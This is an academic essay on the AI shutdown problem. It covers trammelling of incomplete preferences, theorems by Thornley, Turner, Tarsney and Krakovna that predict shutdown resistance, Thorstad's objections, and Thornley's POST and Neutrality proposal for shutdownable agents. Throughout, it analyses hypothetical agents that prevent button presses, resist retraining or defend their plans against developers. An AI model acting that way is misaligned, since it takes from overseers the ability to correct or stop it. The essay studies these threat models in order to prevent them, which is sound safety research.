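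### Trammelling

Even if nobody modifies the agent and it signs no contracts, its own choices might gradually remove its preference gaps. Alignment researchers call this trammelling. For example, once the career chooser has given up Y+ for X, Thornley's rule about past refusals makes her turn down Y every time. One commenter compared an agent that follows the rule to one that completes its preferences by adding a new one whenever a decision comes up.

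According to Thornley, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences exactly when, for every pair of options with a gap between them, it has turned down something it prefers to one of the two. The career chooser's choice between X and Y is settled once she has passed up Y+. Her choice between X and Y+ stays open until she passes up something better than one of them, such as X+. If no such option comes along, the choice stays open forever.

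*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines how far this goes for agents that follow the choice rule Petersen used to show that gaps need not leave an agent worse off. The answer depends on what the agent knows about the choices ahead. Petersen and his co-author on this point, Eric Chen, argue that there is no trammelling if the agent knows all of those choices or has a probability for each possibility. When the career chooser refuses Y after giving up Y+, she is only carrying out her plan, since no plan that ended with Y was ever acceptable to her. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its next steps are predictable, but its choice of direction was arbitrary.

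The argument breaks down when the agent meets a possibility it had never considered. Petersen proves that if the surprise only changes the routes to outcomes the agent already knew about, its choice among them remains as free as before, but new outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose the career chooser thinks she is making a final choice between Y+ and X, takes X, and then unexpectedly gets an offer of Y. An extended version of Petersen's rule bars her from taking Y because she knew she could have had Y+, so her gap between X and Y no longer affects what she does.

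He also proves a limit on this. Suppose someone never ranks a career in music against a career in law, whatever the pay, but within each field prefers the post that pays more. She gives up a music post at $40,000 for a legal one at $60,000. If someone then surprises her with a music post at $30,000, she has to refuse. But if the $40,000 post becomes available again, she may accept or refuse it. However many surprises follow, her choice between the best post in music and the best post in law stays arbitrary. In general, if outcomes divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class but none across classes, it may always choose at least one outcome from each class. Thornley wants his agents to have preferences like these, with no ranking between lives of different lengths.

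The two-scale career chooser doesn't satisfy the conditions of this result. She can compare a career at (6,6) with both X and Y but cannot compare X with Y, so her options do not divide into classes. If she gives up (6,6) for a career at (9,1), she can never later choose X, Y, or any other option that scores 6 or less on both scales, except (6,6) itself. Petersen's proofs for surprises also leave out chance events, though he expects that including them would not change the main conclusions.

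Trammelling can undo the permission not to resist, so that whether an agent submits to correction depends on which options it happened to reject in the past. For example, the system that works on a vaccine and a crop might once have turned down a schedule worth (5,1) for one worth (3,3). If its developers then propose retraining that would give it (5,0), Thornley's rule forbids it to accept, because it disprefers (5,0) to the (5,1) it turned down. It has to resist, even if resisting leaves it with (2.9,2.9). If it had turned down (2.9,5) instead, the rule would forbid ending up with (2.9,2.9), and the system would have to accept the retraining.

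### Permissible plans and actual behaviour

Wentworth objected to Petersen's definition of trammelling, which counts an agent's gaps as intact if several plans were permissible at the start, even though the agent follows only one. Wentworth thinks this moves all the trammelling to the first moment. The agent somehow picks a plan, and from then on it behaves like an agent with complete preferences that fit the plan. For shutdown, he cares about how the agent behaves after it picks. He pictures an agent that chooses arbitrarily between a plan in which people press the shutdown button and one in which they don't, and then actively prevents its operators from changing the outcome.

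Petersen replied that the choices an agent finds permissible show which outcomes it does not mind exchanging for each other. If it finds several plans equally choiceworthy, it does not mind shifting probability between them, and Thornley's proposal relies on this. The plan it actually follows is weak evidence of its preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences might pick B from A, A+ and B today and A+ from the same options tomorrow, which would be impossible if it strictly preferred B.

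Wentworth also worried that the parts of such an agent might trade. If one part cares about futures in which people press the button and another about futures in which they don't, they could agree to cause a press when the first part would gain a lot from it and to prevent one when the second part would gain a lot from that. Petersen answered that, by his theorem, no such commitment would make the agent predictably better off by its own preferences, and asked for an example. Wentworth replied that he was still confused and suspected that they were thinking about preferences in different terms.

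Suppose that in the pizza game John and David, acting as one agent, plan for all three offers in advance and refuse any plan that another plan beats on both utilities. Any plan that survives maximizes some weighted average of the two utilities, so within one game the pair acts like an expected-utility maximizer, as Wentworth says. But nothing requires the pair to use the same weights in the next game, so someone who watched many games could see the gap, as Petersen says. How much this helps depends on how long the games are. An AI system that makes a new plan for every task often shows its gaps. One that treats its whole existence as a single plan might settle every choice at the start, then defend that plan against its developers for as long as it runs.

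Later in the exchange, Wentworth restated his goal as a gap in revealed preferences, meaning the preferences that an agent's choices show. The agent should never spend resources to cause or prevent a button press, but should still spend them to get better results whether or not the button is pressed. He would consider the main obstacle overcome if agents that follow Petersen's rule could have such a gap in a rich environment and without artificial limits on their abilities. Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule combines with the rest of Thornley's conditions, but he thought his results were grounds for optimism. He agreed that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown, which also depends on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal.

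## Theorems that predict shutdown resistance

Wentworth and Petersen disagreed about agents that might interfere with their own shutdown button. Several theorems predict that capable agents will interfere, but their assumptions about the agent are very different. Some require a single utility function, Thornley's main result requires only a few conditions on preferences, and the most general theorem doesn't involve preferences.

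### Preventing, leaving or causing a press

Soares and colleagues (2015) wanted an agent that tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or shut it down, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, roughly summarizes their theorems as showing that agents representable as expected-utility maximizers often have incentives to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button.

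Suppose a maximizer expects utility a if nobody presses the shutdown button and b if somebody does. By lowering the chance of a press from g to f, it gains (g − f)(a − b), which is zero only if a equals b. If continuing has utility 10 and stopping has utility 9.99, the agent has a reason to interfere with the button. To remove that reason, a designer has to make the two utilities exactly equal in every situation the agent meets. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't need this match. The system that works on a vaccine and a crop, for example, may have no preference between continuing and stopping, just as it had none between keeping its goals and being retrained. The prediction that expected-utility maximizers will resist shutdown therefore depends on completeness.

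Thornley's own theorems do not start from a utility function. In his framework, time moves in steps, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, or a possible life of the agent. The agent has beliefs about which trajectories its actions will lead to, and preferences over lotteries between trajectories. At some point it has three actions:

- Prevent: try to stop people pressing the button, which makes the chance of a press f.
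- Leave: do nothing to the button, which makes the chance g.
- Cause: try to bring a press about, which makes the chance h.

Here f < g < h. The actions change only the chance of a press, so the probabilities of what follows a press, or no press, are the same under all three.

Thornley's First Theorem concerns the lottery U that the agent expects if nobody presses the button and the lottery P that it expects if somebody does. If the agent prefers U to P, it will reliably choose Prevent, and if it prefers P to U, it will reliably choose Cause. There are six conditions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out together:

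- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
- It is indifferent between lotteries that differ only by a shift of probability between things it is indifferent between.
- It uses backward induction, predicting its later choices and deciding now in the light of them.
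- It is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in which button action it took.

The proof for an agent that prefers U to P goes like this:

1. The futures after Prevent, Leave and Cause are alike except for the record of which action the agent took, and the agent doesn't care about that record. So it can treat the unpressed futures as a single lottery U and the pressed futures as a single lottery P.
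2. Leave gives P with probability g and otherwise U. Prevent gives P with the smaller probability f and otherwise U, so it offers a higher chance of the lottery that the agent prefers.
3. The agent therefore prefers Prevent to Leave, and by the same reasoning to Cause.
4. Thornley assumes that an agent never picks an action if it strictly prefers another available one. So it picks Prevent.

The First Theorem does not assume completeness, and agents with preferential gaps can satisfy all six of its conditions. Suppose the vaccine and crop system expects (3,3) if it keeps running and only (1,1) if it stops, and that f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Then Prevent is worth (2.8,2.8), Leave (2,2) and Cause (1.2,1.2). Prevent is best on both dimensions, so the system prevents the press even though it has gaps between other options.

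### Where completeness enters

The First Theorem applies only to an agent that prefers U to P or P to U. According to Thornley's Second Theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. *The Shutdown Problem*, a separate essay in which Thornley proposes incomplete preferences as a solution, gives a short version of the proof.

A useful agent must prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, since otherwise it would choose between them at random. Suppose an agent with complete preferences makes money for its owner and prefers a long trajectory that earns $2 to an equally long one that earns $1. Let s be a shorter trajectory, in which somebody presses the shutdown button earlier. If the agent has no preference between s and the $1 trajectory, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. Any improvement breaks indifference, so it prefers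 the $2 trajectory to s. If it has no preference between s and the $2 trajectory, it likewise prefers s to the $1 trajectory. Either way, it has a preference between two trajectories of different lengths. If it ranks a hundred long trajectories by earnings, it must have a preference between s and at least 99 of them.

An agent may prefer either to delay shutdown or to hasten it. An agent that prefers an early shutdown is safer than one that resists, but it is not very useful, especially since it could behave badly on purpose to get people to press the button.

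The proof uses completeness when it treats a lack of preference as indifference. Without completeness, the agent can prefer $2 to $1 and have no preference between s and either amount, just as someone can prefer one legal career to another without ranking either against a career as a clarinetist. The Second Theorem needs completeness. Thornley's proposal for shutdownable agents, POST, starts by dropping it, so that the agent has no preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

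According to his Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will accept early losses to prevent or cause a later press of the button, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up. If the system above weighs later results as heavily as earlier ones, preventing the press raises its expectations from (2,2) to (2.8,2.8), so it will give up almost 0.8 on each scale to do so. This requires a preference about the press, but not complete preferences. An agent can be patient about everything that happens within a life of a given length, giving up one coin today for two tomorrow, and still have a preferential gap between a short life and a long one. Such an agent need not give up anything for a longer life. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds without completeness for agents that already prefer one result of the button to the other, but it needs completeness to cover every patient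 and useful agent.

### Agents that hear a request

David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts the First Theorem but doubts that it describes the situation people worry about. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk than drop it, but prefers to drop it when asked. Thornley's agent compares U and P without being asked to stop, whereas a person who wants to shut down a dangerous AI will presumably tell it so.

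Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may request a shutdown. The request gives the agent evidence that continuing could end badly. Suppose a maximizer values continuing at 10 and stopping at 4. After an emphatic request, it assigns a 1% chance to a disaster that it values at −1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the agent prefers to stop, and by Thornley's own theorem it will help get the shutdown button pressed. The off-switch game, a model in which an uncertain machine defers to a person, relies on similar reasoning. But this works only if the agent assigns the disaster a low enough value. If it values the disaster at only −100, continuing is still worth 8.9, and the agent prefers to continue.

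A request also changes the trajectories that the agent compares. Once people have asked it to stop, an agent that cares about respecting their wishes is unlikely to be indifferent between trajectories in which it blocks the button and ones in which it doesn't. A preference between them violates the last of the six conditions. Suppose the maximizer with values 10 and 4 loses 5 by defying a request, and that f is 0.1 and g is 0.5. Preventing the press is worth 9.4 − 5 = 4.4, and leaving the button alone is worth 7, so the agent leaves the button alone even though its preferences are complete.

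Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to manipulating the button. One difficulty, as the example shows, is that higher stakes can outweigh an aversion of fixed size. If continuing were worth 100, preventing the press would be worth 85.4 (90.4 minus the aversion of 5), while leaving the button alone would be worth 52. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes disobey without being dangerous, as his dog does. He argues that designers need to train in this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and nobody has established that.

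The objection doesn't affect the proof. It shows that an agent with complete preferences might accept shutdown because it cares about human wishes or fears a disaster. Incomplete preferences are therefore only one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If an agent cares about people, the condition about the record of its actions may fail while its preferences are still complete. Thornley's argument still applies to an agent that doesn't care about people, because a request to shut down changes little for it.

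### Counting reward functions

Other theorems describe what agents do under most goals, without specifying any one agent's preferences. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies a standard reinforcement learning model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total, with later rewards discounted.

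In their example, the agent can shut down for good, go left or go right. If it goes left, it can stay forever in one state but can visit the other only on alternate steps. If it goes right, it can stay forever in either of two states. Thorstad considers a reward function that gives 3 to shutdown, 2 to each left-hand state and 1 to each right-hand state, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the right-hand states makes the agent go right, and swapping the rewards of shutdown and the left-hand state where it can stay makes it go left.

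More generally, suppose all the rewards differ and the agent wants the highest long-run average. There are four states where it can stay, and shutdown has the highest reward of these in exactly a quarter of the ways to arrange the rewards, so the agent shuts down in at most a quarter of them. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay if they can reach others, where "tend" means in most rearrangements of the rewards. An agent cannot leave a shutdown state, so these agents tend never to enter one.

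They link this to power, defined as an agent's average ability to achieve its goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent on the right can still choose between two states, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on its own reward function, not on rearranged versions of it. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. With enough states in Dreamland, most reward functions make it optimal to go there. If the theorem's defenders accept this, it follows that developers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in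 Dreamland are much alike, they give up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive. This is a good objection to treating the count as a probability, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others.

The theorem also gives each agent one reward function, so it does not directly cover agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent ends up in one of three states, shutdown, X or Y, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six arrangements. Now give the agent two reward functions, one scoring the three states 10, 5 and 0 and the other scoring them 0, 5 and 10, and rearrange the states for both at once. The two functions always rank the states in opposite orders, so the agent never prefers one state to another. If it shuts down whenever it has no preference against doing so, it will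 shut down in all six arrangements. The prediction that most goals lead to shutdown avoidance therefore depends on completeness. But an agent with the same preferences will avoid shutdown in all six if it keeps going whenever its preferences allow.

### Random utilities and larger sets of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that an agent adds up rewards over time. The agent faces a finite decision tree and maximizes the expected value of a utility function drawn at random. The draw treats all outcomes alike and excludes only the case where the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. One position in the tree gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries.

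Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery another offers and at least one more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the smaller set of lotteries lies entirely in the interior of the larger, so that the agent can shift probability slightly in any direction from each lottery in the smaller set and stay within the larger, it is almost certain to choose the larger set. He applies these results to survival because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery it would get by dying.

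He calls expected-utility maximization a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the argument that exploitation would force agents into it. His stronger result doesn't require all of that assumption. Suppose an agent with gaps in its preferences prefers at least one outcome to another. Any lottery in the interior of the larger set gives every outcome some chance, so the agent can shift a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one and stay within the set. None of the agent's utility functions ranks the new lottery lower, and at least one ranks it higher. So for every lottery in the smaller set, the larger set contains one the agent prefers, and an agent that compares whole plans will choose the larger set. In this form, the claim that agents seek power holds without completeness.

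Shutdown may not fit the form, however. If outcomes include how long the agent ran, an immediate shutdown gives every longer life a probability of zero, so its lottery lies on the edge of the set of possible lotteries and the stronger result does not apply. The weaker result does apply when the surviving agent can still get the lottery it would get by stopping. But an agent with preferential gaps between lives of different lengths may not prefer anything else that survival offers to stopping now, in which case it can stop. Tarsney's prediction about survival therefore needs completeness for agents that distinguish outcomes by how long they ran.

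Power also gives no complete ranking of options, even for expected-utility maximizers. Suppose that, with three possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it pick one outcome to have a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 4/5 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/2 and 3/5, so it prefers the second option. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which option a randomly drawn agent is more likely to choose. He expects the results to predict more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would tempt most maximizers.

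Dmitri Gallow has argued that some goals are useful to almost any agent, but that power is not one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but notes that disempowering people could reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad objects that the power-seeking theorems offer little argument that an agent that resists shutdown would also try to take over the world.

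### Goals that fit the training

Developers do not pick goals at random, so counting all possible reward functions may be a poor guide to a trained agent. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

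In their model, the trained agent meets a new situation from which it cannot reach any state it saw in training. It can shut down, which gives a reward once, or go on to states it can revisit. Rewards are never negative. Suppose the agent can stay in a state R and discounts each step by 0.9, so that staying is worth ten times R's reward, ignoring the first step's discount, which applies to both options. If shutdown gives 12 and R gives 1, shutting down is worth 12 and staying is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and staying is worth 120, so the agent stays.

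In every case, the proof swaps the rewards of shutdown and R. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be larger than R's, because the agent could collect R's reward more than once. After the swap, R has the larger reward and the agent can still collect it repeatedly, so shutdown is no longer optimal. The swap changes rewards only for states the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one. With n states like R, each goal that favours shutdown gives rise to n different goals that don't, so at least n times as many goals favour carrying on.

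To get from this count to a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit it. Their other simplifying assumptions include high patience, rewards that are never negative, and the complete break between training and the new situation. The condition on rewards matters because, if every state gave the agent a negative reward, shutting down would stop its losses.

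In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal likelihood. His example is someone who comes across an unattended albino snake and could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. Having many bad options doesn't make a decent person unlikely to walk away, even if they have never seen an albino snake, because they have learned about theft. He argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

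The CoinRun result partly supports him. The agent learned the wrong goal, but it was a simple one rather than an arbitrary set of numbers for unseen states. However, simple goals can also favour survival. An agent that learned to collect as many coins as possible would have a reason to keep running in almost any new level. So the objection removes Krakovna and Kramar's reason to expect shutdown avoidance without giving a reason to expect compliance. Compliance would depend on what training had taught the agent about requests to stop.

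The swap also requires the agent to have a single reward function. Suppose an agent with incomplete preferences has ten reward functions, one for shutdown and one for each of the nine states where it can stay. Each function gives 12 to its own state and 1 to the rest. The shutdown function favours stopping, by 12 to 10, and the others favour carrying on. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and R in all ten functions, the functions for shutdown and R turn into each other, so the set is unchanged and the agent may stop both before and after the swap. The conclusion that most training-compatible goals lead to shutdown avoidance therefore needs completeness, though for real systems the assumption of equal likelihood may well fail before completeness does.

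### Retargetable decision rules

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents choose optimally. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and returns the probability that the agent picks from each set of outcomes. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, there are n rearrangements of the setting that make B more likely than A. The rearranged settings must all be among those under consideration, and these rearrangements must never turn different settings into the same one. A counting argument then shows that, among all rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B.

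In their small example, Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The table shows how many of the six make Pac-Man more likely to reach fruit than to run into the ghost under different decision rules.

| Rule | Fruit likelier | Ghost likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
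| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random, with odds that grow exponentially with utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick at random and ignore utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every rule except the last is retargetable. An agent that picks the lowest-utility option survives as often as one that picks the highest, because there are two fruits and one ghost. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities behaves this way when B contains n rearranged copies of A.

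The theorem assumes nothing about preferences, so it does not require them to be complete. Whether it predicts shutdown resistance in an agent with incomplete preferences depends on whether that agent is retargetable.

Suppose an agent can stop now or continue to one of two equally long futures, and that it has preferences only between futures of the same length. It may prefer either long future to the other, so there are two possible sets of preferences. Swapping the two long futures turns one set into the other and does not change the choice between stopping and continuing. Swapping the short future with a long one would give the agent a preference between futures of different lengths, which the assumption rules out.

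The agent's behavior then depends on how it chooses when it has no preference. If it always stops, it is no more retargetable than the Pac-Man that always runs into the ghost, but it can still pursue the better long future whenever stopping is not an option. If it tosses a fair coin between stopping and continuing, the two are equally likely under both settings. The theorem's conclusion then holds only trivially, because its inequality reduces to 0 ≥ n × 0.

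A third agent can stop at any of three times and picks one at random. It runs past the earliest time with probability 2/3, so the theorem's conclusion is essentially true of it. But it chooses only when to stop and doesn't take that choice away from anyone. Thornley's Third Theorem predicts that agents will make sacrifices to override people who want to press a button, which is different from picking from a larger set of outcomes.

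Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that useful systems will be retargetable, because people want to direct the same system to many tasks. They compare learning algorithms on Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game. DQN, an older algorithm, cannot learn to leave the first room under any of the item rewards they consider, so changing those rewards cannot direct it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably be directed to many parts of the game.

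An agent with preferential gaps between shutdown times can also be useful in this sense, since its owner can redirect it to any task within a given lifespan. The owner only lacks the ability to redirect it from shorter lifespans to longer ones, which Thorstad counts as a real drawback of POST. So the link between usefulness and retargetability does not rule out such agents.

The theorem can also apply to a training process instead of an agent, with the reward function as the setting. A process that can produce many kinds of agent may be retargetable even if some of those agents are not. If most reward functions then produce agents that avoid shutdown, a developer who picks one without thinking about shutdown has a reason to worry. But if a developer chooses the reward function so that the agent ends up with gaps in its preferences, knowing what most reward functions produce is not enough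 to tell what training will produce. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not apply when an AI's decision-making is not retargetable.

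## How incomplete preferences could make an agent accept shutdown

Thornley proposes building a useful agent that has no preference about how long it runs, which the theorems about shutdown resistance do not cover. A lack of preference does not by itself prevent resistance. The system that worked on a vaccine and a crop had no preference between accepting retraining and resisting it, yet it could still give up nearly everything to resist. A proposal based on preference gaps therefore also has to show why an agent that does not rank long lives against short ones would not give up anything to change how long it lives.

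### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The length of a trajectory is the number of timesteps before the agent shuts down. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a POST agent that cares only about making paperclips prefers a two-timestep trajectory with nine paperclips to one with eight, but it has no preference between either of these and a three-timestep trajectory, whether that trajectory yields no paperclips or a million.

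Thornley uses the paperclip maker because its goals are bad. He wants a condition that keeps an agent shutdownable even if its developers have failed both to give it the goals they intended and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks POST is easier to instil than either the intended goals or the aversion because it is simpler. Whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by doing good work is not. The length of a life is simpler to judge because a developer can measure it with a clock. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents towards POST by cutting their reward when they repeatedly choose lives of the same length.

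### From trajectories to lotteries

A deployed agent rarely knows how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, different-length if they have no possible length in common, and part-shared-length if they share only some lengths. He wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries, and he derives this from POST and three further conditions.

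If two lotteries have no trajectory length in common, POST rules out any preference between a possible trajectory of one and a possible trajectory of the other. By Negative Dominance, the principle that Lederman used against incomplete preferences, the agent therefore does not rank the lotteries.

The choice is harder when the options share only some of their possible trajectory lengths. Suppose A gives $3 in a short trajectory for certain, while B has a 2/3 chance of giving $2 in a short trajectory and a 1/3 chance of giving $5 in a long one. A looks better because it has a 2/3 chance of beating B, and otherwise the agent does not rank the two results. Thornley shows the consequences of this reasoning with six options, whose results depend on which of three equally likely states of the world is the actual one.

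| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option is better than the next in two of the three states, and the agent has no preference between them in the third. F is better than A in the same way, so an agent that always preferred the option with this advantage would have circular preferences, which the second condition, Acyclicity, forbids. The third condition, Non-Arbitrariness, requires an agent that has a preference between any part-shared-length lotteries to also have one wherever the advantage is as clear as it is here. (If an agent needs a clearer advantage than two states in three, a larger table produces the same kind of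 cycle.) The agent therefore has no preferences between part-shared-length lotteries.

Non-Arbitrariness is the least compelling of the three. An agent could prefer A to B and lack the other preferences without ever cycling among its options. But little depends on this condition, because the proof that the agent won't give anything up to change the length of its life uses only the result about different-length lotteries.

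### Why the agent does not choose at random

An agent that lacks a preference between two options, in Thornley's sense, chooses between them at random. One might therefore expect a POST agent to resist shutdown half the time, which would be a poor safety property.

Thornley replies that resisting and allowing shutdown are not different-length options. Suppose resisting gives the agent a 1% chance of a one-step life and a 99% chance of a two-step life, and allowing shutdown reverses those chances. Both lengths are possible under both actions, so the lotteries are same-length and the agent may have a preference between them.

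Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every possible shutdown time a probability above zero, whichever action it considers. An agent that learns by conditionalization can never raise a probability from zero, whatever evidence it gets. If it ruled out being shut down one step after some action, it would go on ruling that out even as its operators reached for the switch. It would also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if it were shut down after one step and gain nothing otherwise.

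The argument assumes an ideal reasoner, and a real system may not be one. A language model that reads "press this and you will keep running" may treat that outcome as certain. It would then see a choice between a short trajectory and a long one, and POST implies that it picks at random. The proposal therefore depends on the agent keeping some doubt about whether its actions will succeed.

### Refusing to pay for a shift

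So far the agent is free to have a preference about resisting shutdown but need not have one. The next condition gives it one. In Thornley's illustration, an ice cream shop gives away a scoop and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. A customer with no preference between any of the flavours would refuse to pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel towards one of them. The customer would also refuse if, instead of charging a dollar, the server made one of the flavours blander.

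Thornley calls the condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Let X be a lottery over X₁, …, Xₙ and Y a lottery over Y₁, …, Yₙ, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. The two lotteries may assign different probabilities. If the agent lacks a preference between any two of the Xs, weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the corresponding Yᵢ, and strictly prefers at least one Xᵢ to its Yᵢ, then it prefers X to Y.

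He gives two reasons to expect competent agents to meet this condition. The first is that breaking it can lead to inconsistent choices. Someone might spin the wheel on Monday, when they could have chosen a flavour directly, but pay to bias it on Tuesday, when they can't choose directly. The second is that training will remove the habit of paying in such cases because it wastes the user's money. A robot that fetches coffee can pick at random between two identical cups, but it wastes money if it pays the barista to hand it the right-hand one.

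The condition requires substantially more than incomplete preferences, as the career chooser shows. Suppose a fair coin gives her either the clarinet at (5,1) or the law at (1,5). This gamble is worth (3,3) on average. She can raise the chance of the clarinet to 90% by giving up a tenth of a point on both scales, whichever career she gets. The new gamble is worth (4.5,1.3), which she does not rank against (3,3), so she may accept the trade. Her preferences are transitive, independent and continuous, and they have the kind of gap that is supposed to help, yet they violate the condition.

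The coffee argument also applies imperfectly to shutdown. Training removes the bribe because the user does not care which cup arrives, but users often do care how long an agent runs. The agent therefore has to apply a habit it learned with cups to choices about how long it runs. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training towards POST made four language models less willing to give something up to influence shutdown, but on the main test they still did so in most cases.

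### Neutrality

Thornley's goal is Neutrality, which means that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between different lengths of life. More exactly, suppose two lotteries X and Y give positive probability to the same lengths of life. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y conditional on each of those lengths, and strictly prefers it conditional on at least one, then it always chooses X over Y. An earlier essay by Thornley used a similar condition called Timestep Dominance.

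The proof is short:

1. Split X by length, so that X₁ is what X gives if the agent's life has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on. Split Y in the same way.
2. X₁, X₂ and the rest are different-length lotteries, so the agent lacks a preference between any two of them.
3. X and Y make the same lengths possible, so every part of each has positive probability.
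4. By assumption, the agent weakly prefers each part of X to the corresponding part of Y and strictly prefers at least one.
5. The condition against costly shifts then says that it prefers X to Y.

Suppose people want to shut down the paperclip maker, and it can allow this or resist. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step, but a second step becomes much more likely.

| Action | Chance of a one-step life | Paperclips in that case | Chance of a two-step life | Paperclips in that case | Expected paperclips |
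|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length of life. In a one-step life, allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives 0. In a two-step life, allowing shutdown gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it.

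This looks like the mistake of refusing to pay in a case from the philosopher James Joyce, where a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not somebody smashes the windshield, the driver will wish they had kept the money. They should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that the driver would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference, because it does not rank a two-step life with two paperclips against a one-step life with one. Its reasoning fits its own preferences, though people who want more paperclips may still regret the result.

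Thornley describes an unpublished argument by Petersen for the same conclusion. It groups together all the trajectories that an agent can rank against each other. Its principle is that the agent prefers one lottery to another if it weakly prefers the first within every group and strictly prefers it within at least one. Under POST, each group contains all the trajectories of a given length, and the principle directly implies Neutrality.

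### When resisting is costly

To get from Neutrality to shutdown, Thornley needs a further condition, Resisting Shutdown is Costly. It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that makes the same lengths possible, that it weakly prefers at every length, and that it strictly prefers at some length. Neutrality then implies that the agent prefers allowing shutdown in that way to resisting, so by Maximality it never resists, however many options it has.

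Thornley thinks the condition almost always holds, because resisting shutdown uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could nearly always have spent on what it values. Trying to get people to press the button also uses resources, so by the same argument a neutral agent would not do that either. But if resisting used no resources and made no difference within any length, Neutrality would not determine whether the agent resists.

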